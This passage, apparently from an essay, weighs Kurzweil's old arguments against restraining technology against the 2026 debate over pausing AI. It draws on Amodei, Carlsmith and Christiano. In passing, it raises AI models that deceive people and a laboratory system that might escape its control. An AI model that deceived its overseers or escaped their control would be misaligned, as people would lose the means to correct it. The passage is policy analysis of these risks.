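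Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. It recovered both times, even though the field had far less to sell than it has now. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thought there was little risk of a halt lasting an extremely long time. She compared the worry to someone on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters say, people are unlikely to forget about it.

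The fear of a permanent AI winter is also hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's own theory. He held that his curves had continued through recessions because investors always had reasons to return. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to fear that a short pause would end AI development. If progress instead depends on investment that could collapse at any time, then governments can slow AI much more easily than he supposed. An opponent of pauses has to choose between these views or explain why governments couldn't slow AI even though a pause could end it.

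### Safety research during a pause

Kurzweil's claim about defenders has a close counterpart in AI, where researchers learn to control models by studying them. For this reason, Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Models then could not significantly deceive people or act coherently in the world, so using them to study the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, so he thinks extra time is now useful.

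His argument only partly justifies the timing. In 2023, companies could have used a six-month pause to improve security or agree on tests, neither of which requires a deceptive model. They would then have had a procedure ready when the dangerous systems arrived.

A pause on training would also take much less from defenders than a ban on biotechnology would have. Researchers would keep every existing model and the chips to study it, and would lose only the chance to study stronger models. The post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* treats that loss as a reason to continue development slowly, since progress on alignment may require more advanced AI. A commenter replied that it may not, because hardly anyone has worked on the theory of alignment. If researchers got stuck, developers could end the pause and build something slightly stronger. The post also asks how anyone would know when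 it was safe to resume, and the commenter answered that developers who continue face the same question about every further step.

Anthropic's own experience supports the commenter. The company backed a large laboratory trial of whether its models help people do dangerous biology, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Kurzweil feared that stopping the field would leave defenders behind, but here they are falling behind because it is advancing. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, treats restraint as part of safety for a similar reason. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) distinguishes the abilities to build each new capability safely, to judge its risks, and to hold back when necessary, the last of which is all that remains if the first two fail.

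More capable AI could be a defence. Amodei expects well-built systems to be among the best tools against careless or malicious ones, much as Kurzweil expected strong AI to protect people from hostile nanobots. Such a defence works against viruses and hackers, but it is no reassurance to anyone who doubts that the defending system is under control. Christiano thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

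### AI in 2026 and GNR in 2000

AI fits Kurzweil's picture of competition better than nanotechnology did. Companies earn money at each stage of its development, and armed forces expect it to give them an advantage. But his argument is most convincing for a technology that also needs only ordinary equipment, and frontier AI still needs much more, including chips from a few makers. This dependence gives governments a means of control that Joy's essay did not anticipate, but it becomes less effective as methods improve.

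The people asking for restraint have also changed. Joy was a computer scientist warning about fields outside his own, and the people working in them mostly ignored him. In 2026 some of the calls came from the heads of the companies that would have to slow down. Small groups whose cooperation everyone else needs have often made restraint possible, although these executives also have a financial interest in its terms.

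The most important difference is who poses the danger. Kurzweil's claims about the underground and about defenders depend on the threat from terrorists, who intend harm and would ignore any ban. Amodei and Christiano mainly fear an accident at a leading laboratory, perhaps one of their own. A pause would keep such a laboratory from building a system that might escape its control, so the people most likely to obey the pause also pose much of the danger. Kurzweil's argument still applies to biological weapons that someone might design with an existing model, and safeguards on those models would do more good than a pause in training new ones.
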